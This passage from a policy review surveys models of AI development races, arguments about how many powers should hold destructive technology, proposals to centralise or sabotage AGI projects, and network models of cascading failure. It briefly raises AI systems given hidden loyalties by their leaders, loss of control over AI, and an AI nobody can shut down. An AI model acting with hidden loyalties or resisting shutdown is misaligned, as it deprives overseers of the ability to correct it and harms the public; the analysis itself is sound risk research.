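It may be more natural to assume that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Gan also works out this case, keeping each lab's hazard at its level in the three-lab case. The hurdle then no longer keeps rising as labs are added. His formula gives about 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. A lab's own research is now equally dangerous however many rivals it has, so it doesn't ignore a growing share of the harm. The prize also becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value,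 because every new lab adds another *B*.

Labs might therefore race less hard as their number grows beyond three. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs, because there are more sources of it. But he used particular inputs and didn't prove the result in general. The claim that more labs make *each lab* more reckless is less well supported than the claim that they make the world more dangerous.

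### Publishing everything at once

One of Gan's remedies is open publication, where every lab publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead. A lab that speeds up brings the final stage closer for everyone but gains no advantage. It also makes every lab's models more dangerous, including its own, so it takes account of all the hazard its work adds. This ends the race and lowers the hurdle to 0.25 per cent, the same as under the common rule.

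This is an extreme form of decentralisation, and it works perfectly only in the model. Gan points out that real releases come with a lag, which gives the publisher a head start until then. With his value of *κ*, a three-month head start would improve a lab's odds against each rival by about 25 per cent. Labs would also keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read what domestic labs published without publishing anything themselves.

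Gan's result is also limited because he mainly considers disasters caused by losing control of AI. His model has no people who might cause harm on purpose, so it can't show publication adding to their number. Publishing a method for making a lethal virus might end the race between laboratories and still be a terrible idea. Releasing a trained AI model also falls far short of publishing every discovery behind it, so actual releases can't test his result directly.

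### One lab's restraint and the White House Accord

If open publication is not achievable, perhaps one lab could set an example by slowing down. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too. Gan's results are less encouraging. When one of his three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring.

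Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties and no provisions on the speed of development. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, since each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

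The accord could still reduce the danger if its audits led companies to do more safety research. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. But the accord doesn't require such an increase, and the model doesn't represent auditing, so it can't show whether an outside auditor would catch a dangerous AI system before release. The model also assumes that each lab picks one research share and sticks to it. If audits let labs see and respond to each other's progress, that assumption would leave out one of the main benefits of auditing.

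### When a shared disaster restrains rivals

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that a disaster large enough to ruin everyone need not make everyone careful. Suppose a country expects its rival to deploy a dangerous technology very soon. Whoever deploys first wins 100 if all goes well, but there is an even chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, while letting the rival go first is worth −500. If the disaster were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −950 and −1,000. Deploying first would still be better by 50, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whoever deploys first.

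Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite a negative expected value, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. He also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because they leave the prize intact. The argument is sound if the rival will deploy regardless. If the rival would wait as long as the country did, the alternative to −450 would be 0, and the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Tan acknowledges a similar contrast with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

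*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

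A firm's own progress increases its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress reduces them at a lower rate *β*. The outcome depends on how large the hazard is, which the authors summarise in a single number, *λ*:

- if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they can't sustain permanent restraint
- if *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium
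- if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The lower boundary is the extra growth in profits both firms would get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is below it, both firms are better off racing. The upper boundary is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above it, even a leader whose rival never slows would do better to slow for a while.

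In between, both firms would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing receives a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. The leader would slow down if it expected the rival to catch up and then slow down too. Tan's result resembles the racing equilibrium here, with the rival's speed taken as given.

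The formulas also imply that two competitors could be safer than one. A firm with no rival would go at full speed whenever a constant hazard was below (1 − *g*)*α*, if its profits grew at the same rate. Two firms can restrain themselves at hazards well below that, because each knows that speeding up would make its rival speed up too and reduce its own profits. But this compares only profits, and a lone developer that cared about the public, or answered to a government that did, might be much more careful.

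Patience helps in this model because the worst risks of a race come later. Garfinkel and Syropoulos found the reverse for war, where patient countries put more value on defeating a rival for good. Neither firm gains such a victory from a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

### What rivals can see

In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, restraint depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. Companies usually test a new model internally before they release it, so rivals may not learn of a breakthrough for months. Fudenberg and Koh treat this delay as a fixed lag. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races through an eight-month lag gains a lead worth four months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

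At intermediate hazards, this can be enough to stop the firms from holding back. They can hold back only if the lag is shorter than some limit, which depends on the hazard and the profits at stake. The firms won't hold back at low hazards even if the lag is short, but at high enough hazards they can hold back whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by reporting on models that the public hasn't yet seen.

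This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models deal with different uses of information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once. Learning how close a rival is can change that choice, but it can't help them enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and the risk of being caught gives each a reason not to cheat. Knowing that a rival has kept its promise to slow down therefore helps safety in a way that knowing its lead is narrow does not.

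Even within the older model, information about capabilities can either raise or lower safety. With enmity at 0.5, a leader who learns that the runner-up is 0.5 behind can take every precaution, but one who learns that the gap is only 0.1 drops most of them. Fudenberg and Koh cite related work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) on how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. When rivals are unequal, the effect of disclosure on safety probably depends on what it reveals, so a general policy of openness or secrecy about capabilities would be hard to defend.

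### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader that is well ahead can also share some of its knowledge in return for the laggard's promise not to race. A similar bargain is central to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up nuclear weapons.

Suppose a laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, so that racing is worth 10 to it, ignoring disasters. The leader offers it knowledge with peaceful uses worth 15 if it leaves the race, and the laggard accepts. With no competitor, the leader can take more time and cut the chance of a disaster from 20 to 5 per cent. If the leader would lose 300 in a disaster, its expected loss falls by 45, so both are better off.

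The pact is harder to sustain if the same knowledge also helps the laggard race. Suppose it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 25 per cent. Once the laggard has the knowledge, it can break its promise, keep the 15 and race for an expected 25 more. The leader could release the knowledge in instalments and stop if the laggard cheated, but each instalment would make cheating more tempting and leave less to withhold. Such a pact works best when the knowledge is valuable in peaceful use but does little to help the laggard catch up. The leader also needs some way to check that the laggard has stopped racing, which again raises the problem of hidden programmes.

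The time a leader gains from a laggard's promise could be more valuable than the example suggests. Fudenberg and Koh describe a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) in which competitors learn more about a risky technology while they wait. A leader with no prospect of learning by waiting would gain less from the promise.

### Why the models disagree about numbers

The size of the prize matters at least as much as the number of competitors. In Gan's model, removing one of three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. Keeping all three but reducing the prize from a half to a quarter of the industry's total value lowers it to 49 per cent. Making a head start half as useful has the same effect. Tan also finds that sharing enough of the winner's prize would remove the conditions for a suicidal race. But if a real technology offers a decisive advantage, the winner might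 be able to ignore any promise to share the prize.

The models also differ on who suffers from a disaster and who adds to the risk. In Polborn's model, competitors can't escape the consequences of their own recklessness and extra competitors bring no extra accidents, so a larger field can be safer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that quits the race is still exposed to everyone else's mistakes, which gives it a reason to stay. Tan proposes making developers pay for unsafe deployment, and calculates that with two players the penalty would have to reach twice each player's loss from a disaster. No court could collect that penalty after an extinction, but Tan responds that a developer can't tell beforehand whether a failure will be small or total, so liability for the failures that people survive would discourage both.

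Labs are probably easier to monitor when there are few of them, although none of these models tests this. Suppose that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of noticing when any one lab secretly speeds up. Their chance of catching every lab that does so is 81 per cent if there are two and only 35 per cent if there are ten. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on the firms watching each other, but there are just two firms, so the model doesn't show whether a larger group could keep this up.

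## Strategic arguments for one, several or many holders of destructive power

Strategists debated the safest number of great powers decades before anyone modelled races between AI laboratories. Their arguments depend on factors that the race models mostly leave out, such as how well governments understand each other and what a government might do once nobody could restrain it.

### Attention divided among rivals

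Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that wars should become rarer and less intense as the number of great powers rises from two to several. According to Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, one of their two reasons was that lasting hostility is less likely among several powers. With only two powers, every dispute sets the same sides against each other, but among five powers, which form ten pairs, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on the next.

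The other reason is that attention is limited. If there are two powers, each can give the other all the attention it has for rivals, but if there are five, each must divide that attention among four rivals, an average of 25 per cent apiece. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a government must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before a quarrel can escalate towards war. If the minimum were 30 per cent, two powers would easily exceed it and five would not. But the argument holds only if governments spread their attention fairly evenly. A frightened government might give 70 per cent to one rival and 10 per cent to each of the others, and that rivalry would look much like a contest between two powers.

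They applied the same reasoning to the kind of arms race that the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described, in which each side's build-up provokes the other's. If two powers each match 80 per cent of the other's increases and one adds 100 weapons, its rival adds 80, the first responds with 64, and so on until they have added 500 between them. If there are five powers and each divides its attention equally among its four rivals, each rival responds to the first 100 weapons with only 20. The power that started the race ends up adding about 167 weapons instead of 278. But because four rivals respond, the first round of responses still comes to 80 and the total still reaches 500.

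Divided attention therefore makes each rivalry milder but does not necessarily reduce total arming. The total falls if governments also assume that a rival's new weapons are mostly aimed at other powers. If that assumption cut each response from 20 to 5, the five powers would add only 125 in all.

Deutsch and Singer said in a footnote that their argument took no account of radical changes in weapons or very large stocks of weapons of mass destruction. This seriously limits its application to dangerous technologies. They also thought that a system of several powers would eventually destroy itself, and hoped mainly that it would buy time if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

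### Why Waltz preferred two powers

Waltz accepted that several powers divide their attention but thought this made them misjudge each other. He argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz, 1988) that in a world of two powers, each government knows who threatens it and who has to respond. With more powers, an ambitious government can hope that its opponents will fail to unite. He thought Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, and Hitler had both hoped for this. Waltz later pointed out that strength also becomes harder to estimate, because governments have to guess which coalitions will hold together.

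Allies of similar strength can also drag each other into war. Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914 because losing its main ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. The United States, by contrast, could refuse to support Britain and France when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, and even put financial pressure on one of them, because its security depended so little on theirs. Waltz saw the close interdependence of the 1914 allies as a danger. He was wary of close ties in general, and also thought it helped that the United States and the Soviet Union traded so little.

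Waltz conceded that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he considered this a lesser evil than miscalculation because at worst it wastes money on unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. That ranking is reasonable for tanks, but less so for a technology that can cause mass harm by accident, because the unnecessary arms are themselves a hazard. His argument gives a reason to expect fewer great wars between two powers, but it also suggests that they may race more.

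Wayman tried to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing two meanings of bipolarity, the concentration of strength in two powers and the grouping of states into two hostile blocs. He compared both with the wars of the major powers from 1816 to 1965. When two powers held most of the strength, the wars that broke out tended to be smaller. Hostile blocs were associated with more war in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. These correlations come from a period with few distinct international systems, so they offer only modest support for his view that Waltz was right about strength and Deutsch and Singer were right about alliances.

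### The trouble with three

Three powers may be a special case. In the standard theory of bargaining, two well-informed states that can trust each other's promises always have some deal that both prefer to war. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that this need not hold for three. For example, suppose three states must divide something worth 100, and any two are certain to defeat the third but would each lose 10 in the war. Whatever the division, the two states with the smallest shares have at most 67 between them. If they attacked together, they would have 80 to split after their losses, so both could gain, and every possible deal therefore leaves some pair with a reason to fight. The problem disappears if each attacker would lose more than about 17, which suggests that very destructive weapons could make three-way bargains easier to keep.

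Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, claims that systems of three powers are more warlike than those with two or many. He finds that the two weaker powers usually combine against the strongest, and that when one power declines abruptly, the others race to prey on it. His three cases, including China's Three Kingdoms, all predate the seventh century, so they are weak evidence about how states that could destroy each other within hours would behave.

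Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* predicts that China's emergence as a third great nuclear power will increase both the risk of an arms race and the temptation to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. But by late 2022, Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* had found only some evidence that the United States, Russia and China were reacting to each other's weapons, and concluded that other factors explained much of what they built. Roberts's *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability* (2000) warned that in a war between two nuclear states, a third might see great benefits in joining late.

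### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons also raised the possibility that weak states could deter strong ones. Waltz and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, debated the consequences in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz thought a gradual spread would make governments more careful, while Sagan thought it would make accidents and mistakes more likely.

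Waltz argued that the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter a nuclear attack, because the attacking government could lose its cities. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review, quotes his claim that even poor states can easily build small forces that would survive an attack, for instance by hiding bombs in trucks or small boats. He argued that once a state has such a force, it gains nothing from having more weapons than its rival, so nuclear weapons should dampen arms races as well as prevent wars. In *Nuclear myths and political realities*, Waltz (1990) called them "a tremendous force for peace" that could provide security at reasonable cost.

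The superpowers kept building weapons long after each had enough to retaliate against any attack. Waltz called this a puzzle whose solution lay inside the two countries. That may be true, but then his theory doesn't explain the arms race to which it seemed best suited.

Sagan's premise was that military organisations with their own routines and interests, not unified rational governments, look after the weapons. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it completes its first bombs or, out of habit, base weapons where an enemy can easily destroy them. Poor states with secret programmes may be unable to test their designs for safety. Sagan cited a United Nations inspector who said of Iraq's unfinished bomb that he wouldn't want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. Waltz answered that small arsenals are easier to guard and that fear of a catastrophe makes people careful.

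The two men were largely discussing different dangers, one deliberate attack and the other accidents. Deterrence can change a decision to attack, but it can't prevent accidents in the same way because nobody decides to have one. Fear may encourage precautions, but only if the people handling the weapons know which precautions are missing.

Waltz's premises also fit nuclear weapons better than other dangerous technologies. The threat of retaliation deters only attackers who can be identified and have something to lose. An engineered virus could spread for weeks before anyone noticed, and investigators might never identify the source. If a hundred laboratories could make one, some might employ people whom no such threat would deter.

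### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) how a group can do harm even if everyone in it means well. For example, five scientists might each know how to make a dangerous virus. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each scientist has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. Any of them can publish alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. The chance of publication is 16 per cent with one scientist and 58 per cent with five. If publication required a majority vote of the five, the chance would be about 3 per cent.

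Giving each of the five a veto would make them less likely to publish something harmful but more likely to block something useful. If each had a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a useful publication as harmful, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them blocked it.

In general, if each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of committing a harmful act, the chance that at least one does so is

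1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This rule gives the earlier figure of 63 per cent for a hundred laboratories with a 1 per cent chance each. For five such laboratories, the combined chance is about 5 per cent a year. Adding years raises the chance in the same way as adding laboratories, so the five also reach 63 per cent after twenty years.

By this arithmetic, Waltz's argument holds only if the spread of nuclear weapons makes states much more cautious. If the number of nuclear states rose from five to ten, each state's annual chance of using its weapons would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent just to keep the total risk the same. If Sagan was right that new nuclear states are more accident-prone than old ones, the older states would have to become safer still to compensate.

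The formula fails when actors respond to the same events. Suppose that nine years in ten are calm, with each actor having a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful act, and that in the tenth year a crisis raises it to 9.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the results change:

| Number of actors | Independent decisions | Shared crisis one year in ten | All always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
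| 5 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% | 1% |

Shared crises cause harmful acts to cluster in the same years, so a year with at least one is less likely. When a crisis comes, about nine of the hundred actors can be expected to commit a harmful act. This clustering helps if one act would be as bad as nine, but not if each act adds to the damage.

Actors also do not all have the same *p*. If five governments each have a 0.1 per cent chance and one reckless group has a 5 per cent chance, the combined chance is 5.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the reckless group. Keeping out one careless holder can therefore matter more than reducing the number of careful ones. Actors can also learn from each other. A scientist who hears that four competent colleagues considered publishing the method and decided against it has good reason to doubt her own judgement.

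### The dangers of a single holder

A single holder of destructive power can do kinds of harm that one holder among several cannot. The unilateralist's curse formula, which implies that a single holder is safest, misses this difference because it treats every harmful act as equally bad.

People of roughly equal power restrain each other. Someone who cheats loses partners, and an organisation that behaves badly has trouble finding staff and customers. A holder that could overpower everyone else would no longer need their goodwill, and it would attract people who wanted that power for themselves. Even a well-meaning government or company could do lasting damage in that position, because if it made a serious mistake, nobody outside could correct it and few people inside might dare to try. Rivals who saw such a holder coming might also arm against it. Waltz observed that excessive strength leads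 other states to build up and combine.

Davidson and Hadshar, who study how societies might govern advanced AI, apply these concerns to a proposal to merge all Western AGI projects into one, or to close all but the leader. The case for it is substantial. A single project would have no Western rival to race against. It would also have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best security, which might make it harder for other countries and criminals to steal a trained model. Pooling computing power could speed up early development and lengthen the West's lead over China, leaving more time to pause when AI first became capable enough to be catastrophic.

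Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the lead would grow. Suppose a merger would lengthen it from three months to nine, and the crucial safety work needs six. If China responded by merging its own projects and cut the lead to four months, the merger would have added only one month, and the lead would still be too short for the safety work. China might also try harder to steal the project's models, or might blockade Taiwan to slow the project down. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause.

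Their main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. Competing projects have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell good systems to the public to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. Its leaders might give those systems hidden loyalties, an undisclosed bias towards the leaders' own interests, and fewer outsiders would be able to discover it. Laws could require the project to share its technology and submit to oversight, but a government could repeal those laws more easily than it could undo competition between rivals.

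They think centralising would probably be net bad, though they stress how unsure they are. This conclusion depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10 per cent chance of leading to disaster, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who put the chance at 50 per cent, and expected a merger to halve it, could accept everything they say about coups and still prefer one project.

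There are also options between one project and several. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Either arrangement would split control, which is closer to distributed power in the strict sense than having many competitors. The approval rule also resembles Gan's common rule on speed, which removed most of the danger in his model without a merger.

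*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, rejects central control more firmly. It argues that nobody should have "a monopoly on intelligence", whether a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or a well-behaved AI. The essay points out that governments have used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, for example, but in hindsight the restrictions were still not worth it. It recommends building safeguards while testing how large the risks are and how well the safeguards work.

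That is sensible advice for harms that people can survive and learn from. The McCarthy comparison is less helpful when the possible harm is a pandemic or an AI that nobody can shut down, because nobody may be able to judge afterwards whether the restrictions were worthwhile. The essay is more persuasive on how hard it would be to reverse centralisation, since revolutionaries who promise to give up power later often keep it.

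### Stopping a rival's project by force

If a technology would give its first holder a decisive advantage, rivals have a reason to stop the project before it is finished. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper adopts the assumptions of Americans who want to race for it. A superintelligence would be decisive only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. But a nuclear-armed rival that believed it could do so would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. A state could avoid that danger if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. In the last case the race would be close, and the state couldn't count on winning.

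In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using this danger as a deterrent. They called this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would make clear that it would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, the bombing of data centres. States would have little reason to seek dominance because they would expect to be stopped.

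A simple calculation shows what this requires. Take a state that can spend 20 on a project with an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, for an expected gain of 30. If rivals would disable the project with probability *d*, it is worth starting only if

50 × (1 − *d*) > 20

Sabotage therefore deters the state if *d* is above 60 per cent. If rivals would detect 70 per cent of such projects and disable 80 per cent of those they detected, *d* would be 56 per cent and the state would go ahead. Deterrence has to be more reliable when the prize is more decisive. If the prize were worth 400, *d* would have to exceed 90 per cent.

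Detection may be difficult. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings are poor guides to what a project can do, because better methods can produce sudden progress with the same equipment. Spies could miss a dangerous project or raise the alarm over a harmless one. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on large data centres being hard to hide, and on hacking and informants to reveal what happens inside them. Katzke and Futerman also think that a project of this size probably could not stay secret. But a would-be saboteur needs to know how close a project is to success as well as that it exists, and its progress is harder to discover.

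Even with perfect information, governments would have to agree on what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas companies improve AI step by step and sell it along the way. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about projects in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors with little human involvement. They want governments to distinguish these from ordinary commercial uses, and suggest inspections by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is doubtful, because the same companies and data centres serve customers and develop the most capable models.

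Sabotage could also lead to war. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so neither side has to act if it works, but preventing a rival from finishing an AI project may require attacking first. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, start with the least violent methods, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help, but they might also make an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman warn that a government might strike because it expected the fighting to stay limited, and it could be wrong. A developer with backups could also recover from quiet sabotage and restart its project, having learned to disperse it and hide it better.

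The unilateralist's curse applies to the saboteurs too. The proposal gives several states the power to stop a decisive bid, but each can use that power without asking the others. If five states could each disable a rival's project, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of attacking a harmless one by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be nearly 10 per cent a year.

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to verify that each side complies. They see the contest as a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, and the outcome if both race is worth 3. Racing alone is worth only 6, because it risks war or losing control of the AI, and being left behind is worth 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than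 43 per cent likely to do so, and inspections could provide that confidence.

But a state that valued racing alone at 14 would race even if it were sure its rival was holding back. Inspections would restrain it only if they exposed the project early enough for the rival to respond.

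## Network models and records of failures that spread

Critics of interdependence worry about cascades, in which a failure in one part of a connected system causes failures in others. Network models only partly support this worry, because the links that spread a failure to other firms also divide the loss among them, sometimes into shares small enough for all of them to survive.

### When sharing a loss makes it worse

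Suppose ten firms can each absorb a loss of 10. A firm that loses more than that fails, and the loss beyond 10 is split equally among its partners. If all ten are partners of one another, a firm that loses 60 fails and leaves 50 for the other nine, which lose about 5.6 each and survive. If the first firm loses 130, the other nine share 120, or about 13.3 each, and all ten fail.

If the firms instead form two separate groups of five, a loss of 60 leaves 50 to split among only four partners, or 12.5 each, so the whole group fails. A loss of 130 also ruins the group but can't spread to the other one.

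| Size of the loss | Failures if all ten are linked | Failures in two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 |
| 130 | 10 | 5 |

The better structure therefore depends on the size of the shock. If every shock were either 60 or 130, the fully linked network would lose fewer firms on average than the two groups unless more than 44 per cent of shocks were the larger size. But simply counting failures understates how bad it is to lose all ten firms, because none is left to help the others recover. If a total collapse were as bad as 100 separate failures, the two groups would be better once large shocks made up about 4 per cent of shocks. For a technology that can cause mass harm, the second calculation is probably more relevant.

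Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi proved a general version of this result for banks that lend to each other in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). In their model, each bank must pay depositors and other outside creditors before it repays other banks, and normally has some cash to spare. As long as a loss at one bank is smaller than the spare cash of the whole system, the safest network is one in which every bank owes equal amounts to all the others. The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes all its interbank debt to one other bank. With ten banks that can each spare 10, a loss of 60 at one bank would bring down five banks in a ring but only one in the fully linked network.

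Once the loss exceeds the system's total spare cash, here 100, the fully linked network becomes as fragile as the ring, and every bank defaults. Fewer banks default in a network divided into groups with only weak ties to each other. Several simultaneous losses have the same effect as one large one, so if two banks are hit at once, the limit is 50 for each bank. These results apply only if banks owe each other enough, because failures don't spread in any of these networks when the debts are small.

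In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, splitting the banks into separate groups leaves depositors and other outsiders with more of a large loss. Likewise, if the ten firms are linked, they absorb 100 of a loss of 130 and outsiders bear 30, whereas a separate group absorbs only 50 and outsiders bear 80. If a dangerous technology caused the loss, the outsiders would be the public.

### More partners, or closer ones

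*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012), an early version of an article published in 2014, uses "integration" for how much organisations depend on each other in total and "diversification" for how many partners share that dependence. It simulates the loss of one asset in a network of 100 organisations, where each organisation owns one asset and other organisations hold half of its value. In the main example, any organisation whose value drops by more than 7 per cent fails and loses everything, so whoever holds a share in it also loses value.

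When organisations average three partners or fewer, under a fifth of them fail, because the network consists of small clusters and a cascade can't spread beyond the cluster where it starts. Between about 5 and 15 partners, a single loss can bring down a large part of the network. Beyond that, cascades shrink again. If an organisation has 20 partners, each holds only 2.5 per cent of its value, so its failure does little harm to any of them. If supply ties work like these shareholdings, a country that replaces one foreign supplier with six could become more exposed to distant failures until it adds enough suppliers to be protected.

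As integration, the share of each organisation held by others, rises from 10 to 50 per cent, cascades get larger. At much higher shares, the initial failure becomes less likely, because an organisation that keeps little of its own asset's value loses little when the asset fails.

Elliott and colleagues also found that ties can weaken the motive to take precautions. The partners of a failing organisation may rescue it to protect themselves. An organisation that expects a rescue can bargain for better terms if its failure would be more expensive, so it has a reason to make itself more fragile. An AI company might reason the same way about government help if its collapse would stop its customers' work. This incentive would matter less for an accident that kills people, because no rescue can undo the deaths.

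### Two systems that need each other

In the financial models, a failure passes from one firm to the next, but a failure can also travel back and forth between two systems. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, give the example of power stations that supply electricity to the computers that control them. In their model, each station depends on one computer and each computer on one station. A station or computer works only if its counterpart works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

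When some power stations fail, the computers they supply go down. This cuts other computers off from the main network, and they stop working too. The stations that rely on those computers then fail, which isolates more stations, and the process continues until nothing else fails.

In a single random network with an average of four links per station, the main body disappears only after random failures remove 75 per cent of the stations. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse once about 39 per cent of the stations fail, according to Buldyrev and colleagues' formula. Just before this abrupt collapse, about 31 per cent of the system still works, and a slightly larger initial failure would reduce this to almost nothing. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network shrinks gradually instead. This would give its operators more warning.

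Well-connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but in this model they make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable to them. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and if that node fails, the hub fails too, however many links it has.

The model is severe because it allows no backups or repairs. Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if enough stations and computers can work without a counterpart. An engineer could therefore remove much of the danger without disconnecting the networks, for example by giving some power stations manual controls.

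### Perrow and the limits of backups

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that engineers could foresee where backups were needed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex, he meant that parts affect each other in ways that operators can't predict or even see. By tightly coupled, he meant that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to think.

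His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After a cooling pump stopped, a relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. Believing the reactor had too much water, the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was ordinary, but nobody had planned for the combination.

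Perrow thought better management couldn't solve the problem. People who run a complex system need freedom to improvise, while people who run a tightly coupled one need to obey a central plan quickly, and he didn't believe an organisation could provide for both. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents given the risks involved. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, crews train constantly, and even a junior sailor can halt deck operations. The researchers concluded that redundancy, training and a habit of reporting mistakes could make hazardous work very reliable.

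Redundancy works best when backups fail for different reasons. If a system and its backup each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, both fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that disables both, the risk of losing both is about eleven times as high. A second backup that shared the fault would barely reduce the combined risk. Perrow pointed out that backups can also make a system more complex. Extra time and spare stock add less complexity.

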